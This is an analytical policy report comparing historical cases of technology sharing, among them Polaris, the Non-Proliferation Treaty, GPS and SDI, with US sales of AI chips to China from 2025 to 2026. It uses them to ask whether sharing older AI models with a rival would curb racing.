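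Macmillan had no contract that obliged the United States to finish Skybolt, so at Nassau he appealed to what he called a "gentlemen's understanding" with Eisenhower and reminded Kennedy that Eisenhower had received the Holy Loch base. Kennedy first proposed to continue Skybolt as a joint project, according to The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*. The two then agreed that Britain would buy Polaris, the missile carried by American submarines, and build the submarines and warheads itself. Britain would assign the force to NATO except when its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

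Britain ended up with a better weapon than the one it had lost, because submarines are much harder to find than airfields. Macmillan agreed that Polaris was more than a substitute for Skybolt. But Time's *The Allies After Nassau* reported that Britain had put $28 million into Skybolt and might have to spend another $1 billion on submarines. The first submarine, HMS Resolution, did not fire a Polaris missile until 15 February 1968, according to CVCE's *De Gaulles erstes Veto*, nearly eight years after Watkinson's announcement. Britain relied on its bombers in the meantime.

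Britain never went back to building its own long-range ballistic missile for military use, which is the best evidence for the satisfaction view in any of these cases. But Britain had strong reasons to trust its supplier. The United States was bound by treaty to defend Britain, had bases there, and did not want to bring down a friendly prime minister. Kennedy replaced Skybolt within days. A Chinese leader could hardly expect an American president to offer something better if a promised delivery failed to arrive.

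Even Britain resumed research when its Polaris missile began to age. The United States began replacing Polaris with Poseidon in the early 1970s, but Britain kept Polaris. British governments then spent about £1 billion, for years in secret, on Chevaline, a project that improved Polaris's chances of getting past the missile defences around Moscow. A recipient can be content with an older system and still spend heavily to improve it once it fears the system no longer works.

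### France refuses the same missile

Kennedy also offered Polaris to France on terms similar to Britain's, hoping to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. He discussed the idea with the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, soon after the Nassau meeting, according to Alphand's report of 31 December 1962 (CVCE, 2001). Kennedy thought the three Western nuclear powers could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by offering other states arrangements like the one agreed at Nassau. Alphand was sceptical, and said that other European countries, starting with Germany, would eventually want their own weapons.

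The offer was worth less to France than to Britain. Kennedy recognised that France had kept its independence but was less advanced, and that nobody could say if or when French industry could make a thermonuclear warhead to fit the missile. France also had no submarine ready to carry one. France would therefore have had to do much of the hardest work anyway, and then assign the result to a NATO force.

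France's president, Charles de Gaulle, seemed unsure that Kennedy's offer of the missiles was real. When a reporter mentioned the offer at a New Year reception, he answered, "Are you really sure?", according to Time's *France*. On 14 January 1963, he refused the missiles, the proposed NATO nuclear force and Britain's application to join the European Economic Community (Steininger 1996, *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*).

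French strategists had an argument for refusing any such offer. General Pierre Gallois held that no country could guarantee another against nuclear blackmail, because the consequences of keeping the promise would be too severe. An aggressor would not believe that Washington would risk its own cities for Paris. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this became the official French position. More reliable deliveries won't satisfy a government that accepts this argument, because it doubts that the supplier would help in a war.

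Washington tried again later in 1963. It was willing to share nuclear know-how if France would accept some form of multilateral force, according to Time's *Cold War*. France continued alone. It had tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Its first missile submarine entered service in December 1971, nearly four years after Britain's HMS Resolution first fired a Polaris missile. The French missiles had a shorter range than the Polaris missiles de Gaulle had turned down.

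Independence therefore delayed France by several years and gave it a worse missile at first. The United States still helped later, secretly advising French weapons designers in the 1970s, often by telling them whether they were on the right track. By then France already had a working force, so it could take the advice without depending on it.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty buy restraint?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the only one of these arrangements that asked most of its members to give up a technology, and far more states accepted it than refused. Stafford and Trager model their bargain between a leader and a laggard on the treaty, which they read as a trade. Under the treaty, states with nuclear weapons help the others use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the others promise not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency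 (IAEA) passes on technical knowledge and inspects nuclear sites.

Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries can make nuclear weapons but only nine have, although observers at the start of the nuclear age expected dozens. They acknowledge other causes, such as the protection nuclear powers give their allies, but think civilian aid helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them.

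The political scientist Dane Swango, who studied the American role in designing the treaty, denies that it was a trade of this kind, and a good deal of evidence supports him. The United States had offered other countries peaceful nuclear help since the 1950s, and the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the treaty. States that signed were mostly protecting access to help they could already get, and states that didn't sign could often get it too. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment technology, and a French company contracted in 1976 to build two reactors in South Africa, though neither buyer had joined the treaty.

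Some suppliers did demand commitments in return, however. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada insisted that South Korea ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it would supply a reactor, and South Korea did so in 1975. But that condition was Canada's own, and the treaty did not stop other suppliers from selling on easier terms. A lag treaty would have a similar weakness if a third country could sell or give China models as good as the ones Washington was delivering.

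Stafford and Trager's two examples are also less clear than they look. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, when it wanted to buy foreign power reactors, but did not begin building its first one until 2022. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads it had inherited, which it did not fully control, in exchange for reactor fuel, money, and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Ukraine received the fuel, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Any government now considering such an exchange will remember that Russia broke its promise.

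Civilian nuclear technology also differs from an older AI model because it meets a separate need from the weapon. A state can't use a power reactor in place of a bomb, but it might use last year's model as a weaker substitute for this year's. The treaty is closer to sharing a narrow medical model with a state that gives up general ones. If the treaty succeeded, that supports this kind of offer more than it supports sharing older models after a delay.

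### Does civilian nuclear aid encourage weapons programmes?

A civilian reactor can help its owner build a bomb, because civilian and military programmes use some of the same scientists, materials and equipment. India's 1974 nuclear device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Researchers disagree about whether India's case is typical.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He argued in 2009, and more fully in a 2012 book, that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, particularly if they also faced a military threat. The help gave them trained staff and made a weapon look cheaper and more achievable. The temptation to build one therefore came partly from the help itself, as the subsidy view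 of lagged sharing would predict.

Christoph Bluth and others disputed this in an exchange with Fuhrmann in 2010. The main difficulty is working out whether the aid or the desire for a bomb came first. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so aid and weapons programmes would occur together even if aid never persuaded a government to seek a bomb. Mao, for example, already had a weapon in mind when he accepted a research reactor for China. Matthew Kroenig, who also took part in the exchange, had found in separate work that the danger came from sensitive help, such as bomb designs and plants for making weapons material. If he is right, ordinary reactors matter much less.

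In 2017, Nicholas Miller argued that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepted that such a programme improves a country's technical ability, but argued that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, since it may rely on foreign suppliers for its reactors and fuel.

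Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, since a country can receive nuclear aid without ever generating nuclear power. Their findings are compatible to some extent, because aid makes a weapon easier to build, while dependence on continuing aid gives a country more to lose by building one. Which effect is stronger should depend on how much the recipient needs the next delivery. A recipient of AI weights would need it less than a country that must import reactor fuel every year, so the restraint Miller found would be weaker with weights than with API access.

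Both sides of this dispute rely on few cases. Only a few dozen countries have ever explored nuclear weapons, and fewer built them, so a handful of doubtful classifications can change a statistical result. This problem least affects the finding that most recipients of civilian nuclear aid never tried to build a bomb.

### A free navigation signal

Satellite navigation is a test case for what states do when a technology is free, good enough for most purposes, and offered without any demand for restraint. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and let anyone use a civilian signal. Until 2000, it deliberately degraded that signal, so civilian receivers could be off by as much as 100 metres, while American forces had a far more accurate signal.

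On President Clinton's orders, the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal on the night of 1 May 2000. Civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times more accurate. In principle, this should have weakened the case for a rival system, since the free signal was now much closer to the best one.

Other governments built rival systems anyway. China launched the first satellite of its own system, BeiDou, at the end of October 2000, six months after the improvement, under a programme it had approved in 1994. The European Union approved Galileo's development in 2002, although several member governments had hesitated over the cost and American officials had lobbied against it. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo Europe would become a technological vassal of the United States. Galileo began its first services in 2016, and BeiDou has covered the whole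 world since 2020.

Europe clearly had reasons besides accuracy for spending roughly €10 billion on a system that did much the same job as GPS, which its citizens could already use for free. The US military controlled GPS, and when Clinton improved the civilian signal, his government announced that it could still deny GPS to a particular region if American security required it. The free service was therefore more like API access to an AI model than a gift of the model's weights. Europe also hoped to create jobs and win a share of the market for receivers.

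Most EU members were American allies, so their decision is more striking than China's. China had also depended on Europe. In 2003 it agreed to invest in Galileo, but the Europeans kept it away from the sensitive parts of the project, and China then put more effort into BeiDou.

Europe and China kept using GPS after building their own satellite navigation systems. An ordinary phone now combines signals from several systems, which is more accurate and reliable than using one. Relying on the American signal worked well alongside having their own, and the United States lost little. But the offer of a better free signal did not discourage them from building their own satellites.

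### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan was the only leader in these cases to offer an avowed rival his country's best future technology. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to produce a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, worried that a country with such a shield could attack without fear of retaliation, and Reagan responded that he would share it.

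Reagan and Gorbachev argued about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence programme, at Reykjavik in October 1986. The American side proposed that both countries stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, for ten years and continue the research, development and testing it allowed, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). Both would eliminate their ballistic missiles over the same period. Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory. Reagan's promise to share the technology was meant to make Gorbachev less worried about what the programme would produce.

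Reagan promised to give the Soviet Union the most advanced missile defence in the world, at an unspecified date, after it had given up its missiles. Gorbachev did not believe him. "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us," he said, according to a newspaper account quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*. His doubt was reasonable, because five years earlier Reagan had banned the sale of American equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

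After the talks failed, Gorbachev said in a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the United States was using SDI to make a breakthrough to military superiority. The National Security Archive reports that, according to Politburo notes, he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on further SDI research by 30 October, but it was too late for a deal. This concession on research did not require him to trust the offer to share.

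The two sides never tested the promise, because SDI never produced a working shield and the United States ended the programme in 1993. But Gorbachev's reason for doubting it applies directly to lagged sharing. He judged the promise by how the United States was treating smaller requests at the time. A leader that wanted its rival to believe it would deliver models on schedule would do better to start by selling or sharing something modest and continue through a few quarrels.

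### What distinguished the states that settled?

The cases differ in how friendly the two states were, whether the recipient could count on the supply, and whether it could have built the technology alone.

| Offer | Relationship | Reliability of supply | Could the recipient build its own? | Its own programme afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles and bomb design to China | Allies becoming rivals | Ended within three years | Yes, more slowly | Continued |
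| Skybolt, then Polaris, to Britain | Close allies | First missile cancelled, then replaced | Yes, at high cost | Missile dropped, warheads continued |
| Polaris to France | Allies who disagreed about independence | Never tested | Yes, more slowly | Continued |
| Civilian nuclear technology under the treaty | Mixed | Good for most members | About 40 could build a bomb | Most built no weapon |
| GPS signal to Europe | Mostly allies | Good, but under US military control | Yes | Built Galileo |
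| GPS signal to China | Rivals | Good, but under US military control | Yes | Built BeiDou |
| SDI to the Soviet Union | Rivals | The technology did not exist | Uncertain | Refused the offer |

Alliance with the supplier was not enough to make a state accept a second-best offer, since France and the European Union both built their own systems. Reliable supply does not explain the choices well either. GPS was the most dependable offer in the table, yet two recipients duplicated it, while Britain stayed with its supplier even after the supplier cancelled the weapon. The ability to build alone is a better predictor, because nearly every state that could build its own system did. The main exceptions are Britain and the many treaty members that could have made a bomb but chose not to. A good number of those members, including West Germany and Japan, had a nuclear power committed to defending them.

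In the rows where the two states were rivals or becoming rivals, no recipient cut its own programme. China is a rival of the United States, is only months behind it in AI, and has the engineers to continue alone. On this evidence, China would probably accept the older models and keep building its own.

The table is weak evidence, though, because it has only seven cases, chosen because they are famous. Many governments have bought export versions of foreign tanks and aircraft, weaker than the supplier's own, and never tried to make better ones. Historians rarely write about those decisions. Most of these buyers could not have built such weapons alone, so adding them would strengthen the link between a state's ability to build a weapon and its refusal to settle for a weaker one. But they might also include some capable states that readily accepted the weaker version.

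More importantly, almost none of these offers required a rival to stop its own program. The Soviet Union wanted China's political support, and the United States asked nothing in return for GPS. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did require restraint, but it let the strongest rivals keep their weapons. No two great powers have tried a guarantee under which deliveries end if the recipient races.

Second place may also be less comfortable in AI than in nuclear missiles. Britain needed Polaris to reach Moscow, and Polaris could still do that after the United States had a better missile. An older AI model's usefulness to its owner may depend much more on what the leader's newest model can do, for example if the newest model can break into systems that the older one is defending.

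## What has China done with access to older American chips?

Since 2025, the United States has been willing to sell China some older AI chips but not the newest. The Chinese government has let in only a small fraction of the chips that Washington approved and has kept funding Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies, however, have tried to buy far more American chips than they could get. This is the closest current test of a bounded lag because it involves the same two states, but Washington never guaranteed the supply or asked China to limit its own research in return.

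Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of powerful chips, linked together for weeks or months. Running a finished model, which is called inference, can use weaker chips, though a popular service needs a great many of them. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most developers prefer for both training and inference.

### Two generations behind

For years before 2022, American officials tried to keep China about two generations behind in chipmaking. A new generation, meaning a manufacturing process that fits smaller components onto a chip, arrived every two or three years. Officials reviewed each sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and did not allow sales of the newest kinds. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) describes the general aim as a lead of one to two generations in key technologies.

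The practice limited what China could buy but didn't guarantee it access, and the limit didn't hold. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that China had been seven to ten years behind the United States in chipmaking in 1986 and was now two years behind or less. It also found that China's advanced plants were less than one generation behind the commercial state of the art. The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than thirty countries coordinate their export controls on military and dual-use goods, but other members did not share American worries about China and sold it chipmaking equipment.

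The gap then stopped closing. A 2008 GAO follow-up found that Chinese chipmaking had continued to advance but remained one generation behind. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes an assessment that Chinese firms were still two generations behind, as they had been five years earlier.

The Chinese state had not settled for this position. In the late 1990s it backed a joint venture with Japan's NEC, a chip plant in Shanghai that cost roughly $1 billion. In 2006 it adopted a long-term plan for indigenous innovation, with targets for 2020, according to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter by USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China. It backed its 2014 goal of world leadership in semiconductors with state financing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, even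 though Chinese companies could still buy nearly any American chip they wanted at the time.

Those companies behaved differently from the state. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company once held 95% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. While good American chips were on sale, Chinese AI developers had little reason to buy worse domestic ones, however much the government was spending on chip factories.

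### The largest possible lead

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would abandon its "sliding scale" approach, under which it had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. On 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

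Suppose each generation doubles a chip's performance. Under a sliding scale set two generations behind the best chip, China can always buy chips with a quarter of the best chip's performance. If the limit instead stays fixed at today's level, that share falls to an eighth after one more generation and a sixteenth after two. A sliding scale resembles lagged sharing because it moves with the frontier. The 2022 controls set a fixed limit, and Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Biden administration then lowered it.

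Nvidia designed chips for China to fall just below the US export limit, and Washington tightened the rules a year later to cover them, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The US introduced a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore.

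### Beijing turns down the H20

Nvidia's H20 was another weakened chip for the Chinese market. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 by requiring licences, then said in July that it would grant them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. He also said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. If Chinese developers kept writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other Chinese makers would struggle to find customers. Lutnick was counting on something like the replacement effect seen among Chinese carmakers.

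Saying openly that an offer is meant to create dependence gives the recipient a good reason to refuse it. The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting. At the end of July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which are hidden ways to access or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated.

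In August, Chinese authorities told companies to stop buying the H20 on security grounds. Nvidia, which had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips, halted production, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In September, the Cyberspace Administration went further and ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

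Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips and had begun testing them, according to diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*, a Lithuanian news report. Regulators had concluded that Chinese processors now performed about as well. Chinese makers hoped to triple their output of AI chips the following year, and officials expected that to meet domestic demand.

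### The H200, from permission to delivery

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that Washington still refused to sell. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the 910C, and can move data in and out of memory 50% faster. They cite reports that the administration planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art".

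Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped H200 sales to China would slow its push for chip independence without giving up the American lead. According to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the January 2026 rules capped sales to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers, required testing in the United States and imposed a 25% tariff.

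Chinese officials held emergency meetings about Nvidia's H200 chip in December, and one proposal would have made companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. In March, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that both governments had cleared the sales, and Nvidia restarted production, according to *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

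Even so, almost no H200s reached China. By May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy or distribute the chip, but Nvidia had delivered none. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

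By then Beijing had begun to relent. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) cites analysts who said the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. According to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference.

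ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved each purchase separately and told companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong. The city's data centres could not run them, so permission to keep chips there was close to a refusal. Nvidia's stock of about 500,000 H200s would need roughly 625 megawatts, and all of Hong Kong's data centres have about 581.

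By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. The sales figure doesn't show how many chips entered the mainland. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed how many chips Washington had approved.

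| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for which companies sought US licences | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Chips that Washington approved | More than 879,000 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| H200s that Beijing might allow for training, as of July | Fewer than 200,000 | AsiaOne |
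| Reported deliveries to the mainland | About 10,000 each to several companies | AsiaOne |

The first two rows cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. They also include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. If "several companies" means five, the reported deliveries are about 6% of what Washington approved. A small number of additional chips entered China through intermediaries.

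In November, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). That would be a true rolling lag, though he did not commit to it. That month, his administration also introduced a rule requiring data centres to get American approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips, which blocked much of the overseas renting.

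### What the companies wanted

Chinese companies kept trying to buy American chips while their government limited the supply. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies wanted the card mainly for inference, and could still buy it, though it is weaker than the H200. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million, twice what Nvidia could reportedly make for the whole world in 2027.

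These orders probably overstate real demand. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which gave buyers good reason to order far more than they needed. Prices are better evidence of demand. By the end of October, traders in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. In late November, some asked about $3 million for a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which costs around $550,000 in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Some of those offers may have come from scammers.

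DeepSeek may have had particular trouble getting Chinese chips. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek had already tried repeatedly to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

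If Beijing had let them, Chinese companies would probably have bought hundreds of thousands of H200s and fewer chips from Huawei. American officials were largely right about how companies would respond, but the purchases needed Beijing's approval. Under a lag treaty, the Chinese government would likewise decide how anyone could use the delivered models. Companies' eagerness for an older product is weak evidence of whether their government would stop funding an alternative.

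### Why did Beijing hold back?

Beijing discouraged foreign chips where domestic makers could compete and allowed some where they couldn't, which is consistent with wanting to protect its chipmakers. Chinese chips were good enough to run many models, so American chips would have taken those sales from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies still needed Nvidia's chips to train frontier models.

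Protecting domestic chipmakers is hard to separate from seeking self-reliance, because guaranteed customers are one of the main ways to build a self-reliant industry. The two motives would lead to different policies once Chinese chips could match Nvidia's in training. A government that only wanted to help young companies grow could then let foreign chips back in, while one that wanted independence for security reasons would keep them out, or at least make sure the country could do without them.

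Beijing had good reason to fear a cut-off. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them in July, approved a much better chip in December and tightened its rules again in November 2026. But that fear alone doesn't explain refusing chips that are available now. Chips keep working after the supplier stops selling, so a buyer who fears a cut-off might stockpile them. The refusal makes more sense if Beijing wanted to preserve domestic chipmakers as a fallback. If they lost their customers for three years, they might be unable to replace Nvidia when the supply stopped.

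Beijing's suspicion of backdoors may be sincere. Engadget reports that it worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, which has to pass through American territory before export. Nvidia has also built optional software that could show which country a chip is in, and members of Congress want to make such tracking mandatory. However, Beijing approved the H200 for training at some of China's leading AI companies, where a compromised chip could expose the country's best models. If officials believed in the danger, they considered it tolerable there. Security concerns better explain Beijing's separate decision to bar foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

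Beijing may have refused older chips as a way to bargain for better ones, but this explanation is the hardest to test. Chips are part of a wider dispute that includes tariffs and rare earths, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the latest American restrictions in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump moved from the H20 to the H200 within five months. But Beijing then refused most of the H200s too, which would be odd if it had mainly been holding out for a better chip.

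Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance, by protecting domestic chipmakers from competition, best explains why it refused older American chips. It also seems to have been too optimistic about domestic supply. In September 2025, officials reportedly thought domestic output would soon be sufficient, but ten months later they were approving H200s to relieve a shortage. Because the refusal depended partly on that forecast, a worse shortage might lead them to accept more American chips.

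Beijing wanted the H200, an older American chip, for training new Chinese models and discouraged its use for ordinary services, where it could have met demand without advancing the frontier. This is almost the reverse of what lagged sharing is meant to achieve, which is to give a rival something to use instead of racing. The number of chips was small, but Beijing's preference favours the view that older chips subsidise a rival's racing over the view that they satisfy its demand.

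### Spending before and after October 2022

China spent heavily on chip self-reliance before the controls and even more afterwards. Its main national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised money in three rounds.

| Round | Launched | Capital (billion yuan) | Increase on previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 | – |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | 69% |

The third round, worth about $47 billion, was as large as the first two together. China's purchases of chipmaking equipment also grew, from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024. These figures suggest that losing access made self-reliance more urgent, though they leave out much of the support chipmakers get from local governments, state banks and tax breaks.

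They can't show how much more urgent, because spending was already rising quickly. The first two rounds came when China could buy advanced American AI chips freely, which is strong evidence that access alone did not satisfy the state. But the second round also came after Washington temporarily barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts in 2018, which nearly destroyed the company, and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. Chinese officials therefore had reasons to distrust the supply well before the October 2022 controls, so the earlier years are not a clean example of secure access.

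Much else changed at about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls, and demand for AI chips grew enormously in countries that faced no restrictions. The controls also covered chipmaking equipment, and some of China's later equipment purchases were stockpiling ahead of further restrictions. A country that loses the means to make chips may spend more even if it can still buy finished ones.

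The partial return of access since 2025 doesn't solve the problem either. A fall in Chinese state spending after large deliveries of H200s would have supported the satisfaction view, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, so this couldn't be tested. And because the American offer could end at any time, Beijing's refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a guarantee it trusted.

### Many older chips can replace a few new ones

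Phillips-Robins and Tan argue that American policy has focused too much on keeping China's chips a generation behind and too little on how many chips China gets. AI developers can link chips together, so many older ones can do the work of fewer new ones. They estimate that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China. Selling China enough older chips could shrink that advantage even if it never received a new one.

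For example, suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. The United States buys another 50 and lets China buy half as much, 25. The American advantage falls from tenfold to about fourfold. The January 2026 cap applies only to the H200 and similar chips, so its effect would be smaller at first. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that the effect would grow if Washington applied the same cap to more powerful chips.

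The H200s waiting in Hong Kong matter because there are so many of them. The 600,000 chips have about as much processing power as 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. That is close to Huawei's total output of AI chips in 2025, which the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at 800,000. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 that year, and at that rate the stock in Hong Kong would equal about four years of production. The leaked DeepSeek transcript puts Huawei's capacity for 2026 at roughly 750,000 chips.

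One proposal recommends selling China chips no better than the best it can make in commercial quantities, and limiting the number so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times as much computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1. Both proposals set a minimum American lead, but a guaranteed trailing position also needs a maximum. Neither proposal would require Washington to sell more chips if the ratio reached 20 to 1.

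Such a ratio would also be hard to measure, because analysts would have to estimate China's existing stock of chips, its production, smuggling and how long chips last. Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four, so the two governments could easily disagree about whether the leader had kept its promise. A treaty on models would avoid some of this, because the recipient would at least know whether the weights had arrived.

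### How a model differs from a shipment of chips

Chips give their seller more lasting influence than model weights do. Weights only become outdated, while chips wear out or become too inefficient to run, so the buyer needs replacements. If chips lasted five years, a state that relied on imports would have to replace about a fifth of its stock every year, and a cut-off would hurt more with each year that passed.

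Chips are also easier to ration than model weights, which anyone holding a copy can duplicate. Beijing could approve 10,000 H200s for one company and leave the rest in Hong Kong, and Washington could count the chips it licensed.

That difference makes Phillips-Robins and Tan's advice on quality hard to apply to models. China can still use chips no better than Huawei's, because Huawei can't make enough of them. But DeepSeek can copy its own model as often as it likes, so another model no better than that one would be nearly worthless. A leader therefore can't make lagged sharing safe by sharing only models no better than the rival's own.

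An imported H200 competes with Huawei's chips but helps DeepSeek and Alibaba, which need it to build their models, whereas delivered model weights would compete with DeepSeek and Alibaba. China's response to chips is therefore better evidence of whether it would protect a domestic industry than of whether its AI developers would stop training models. If Beijing treated weights as it treated the H200, it would give them to its leading laboratories for research and discourage hospitals and ministries from using them.
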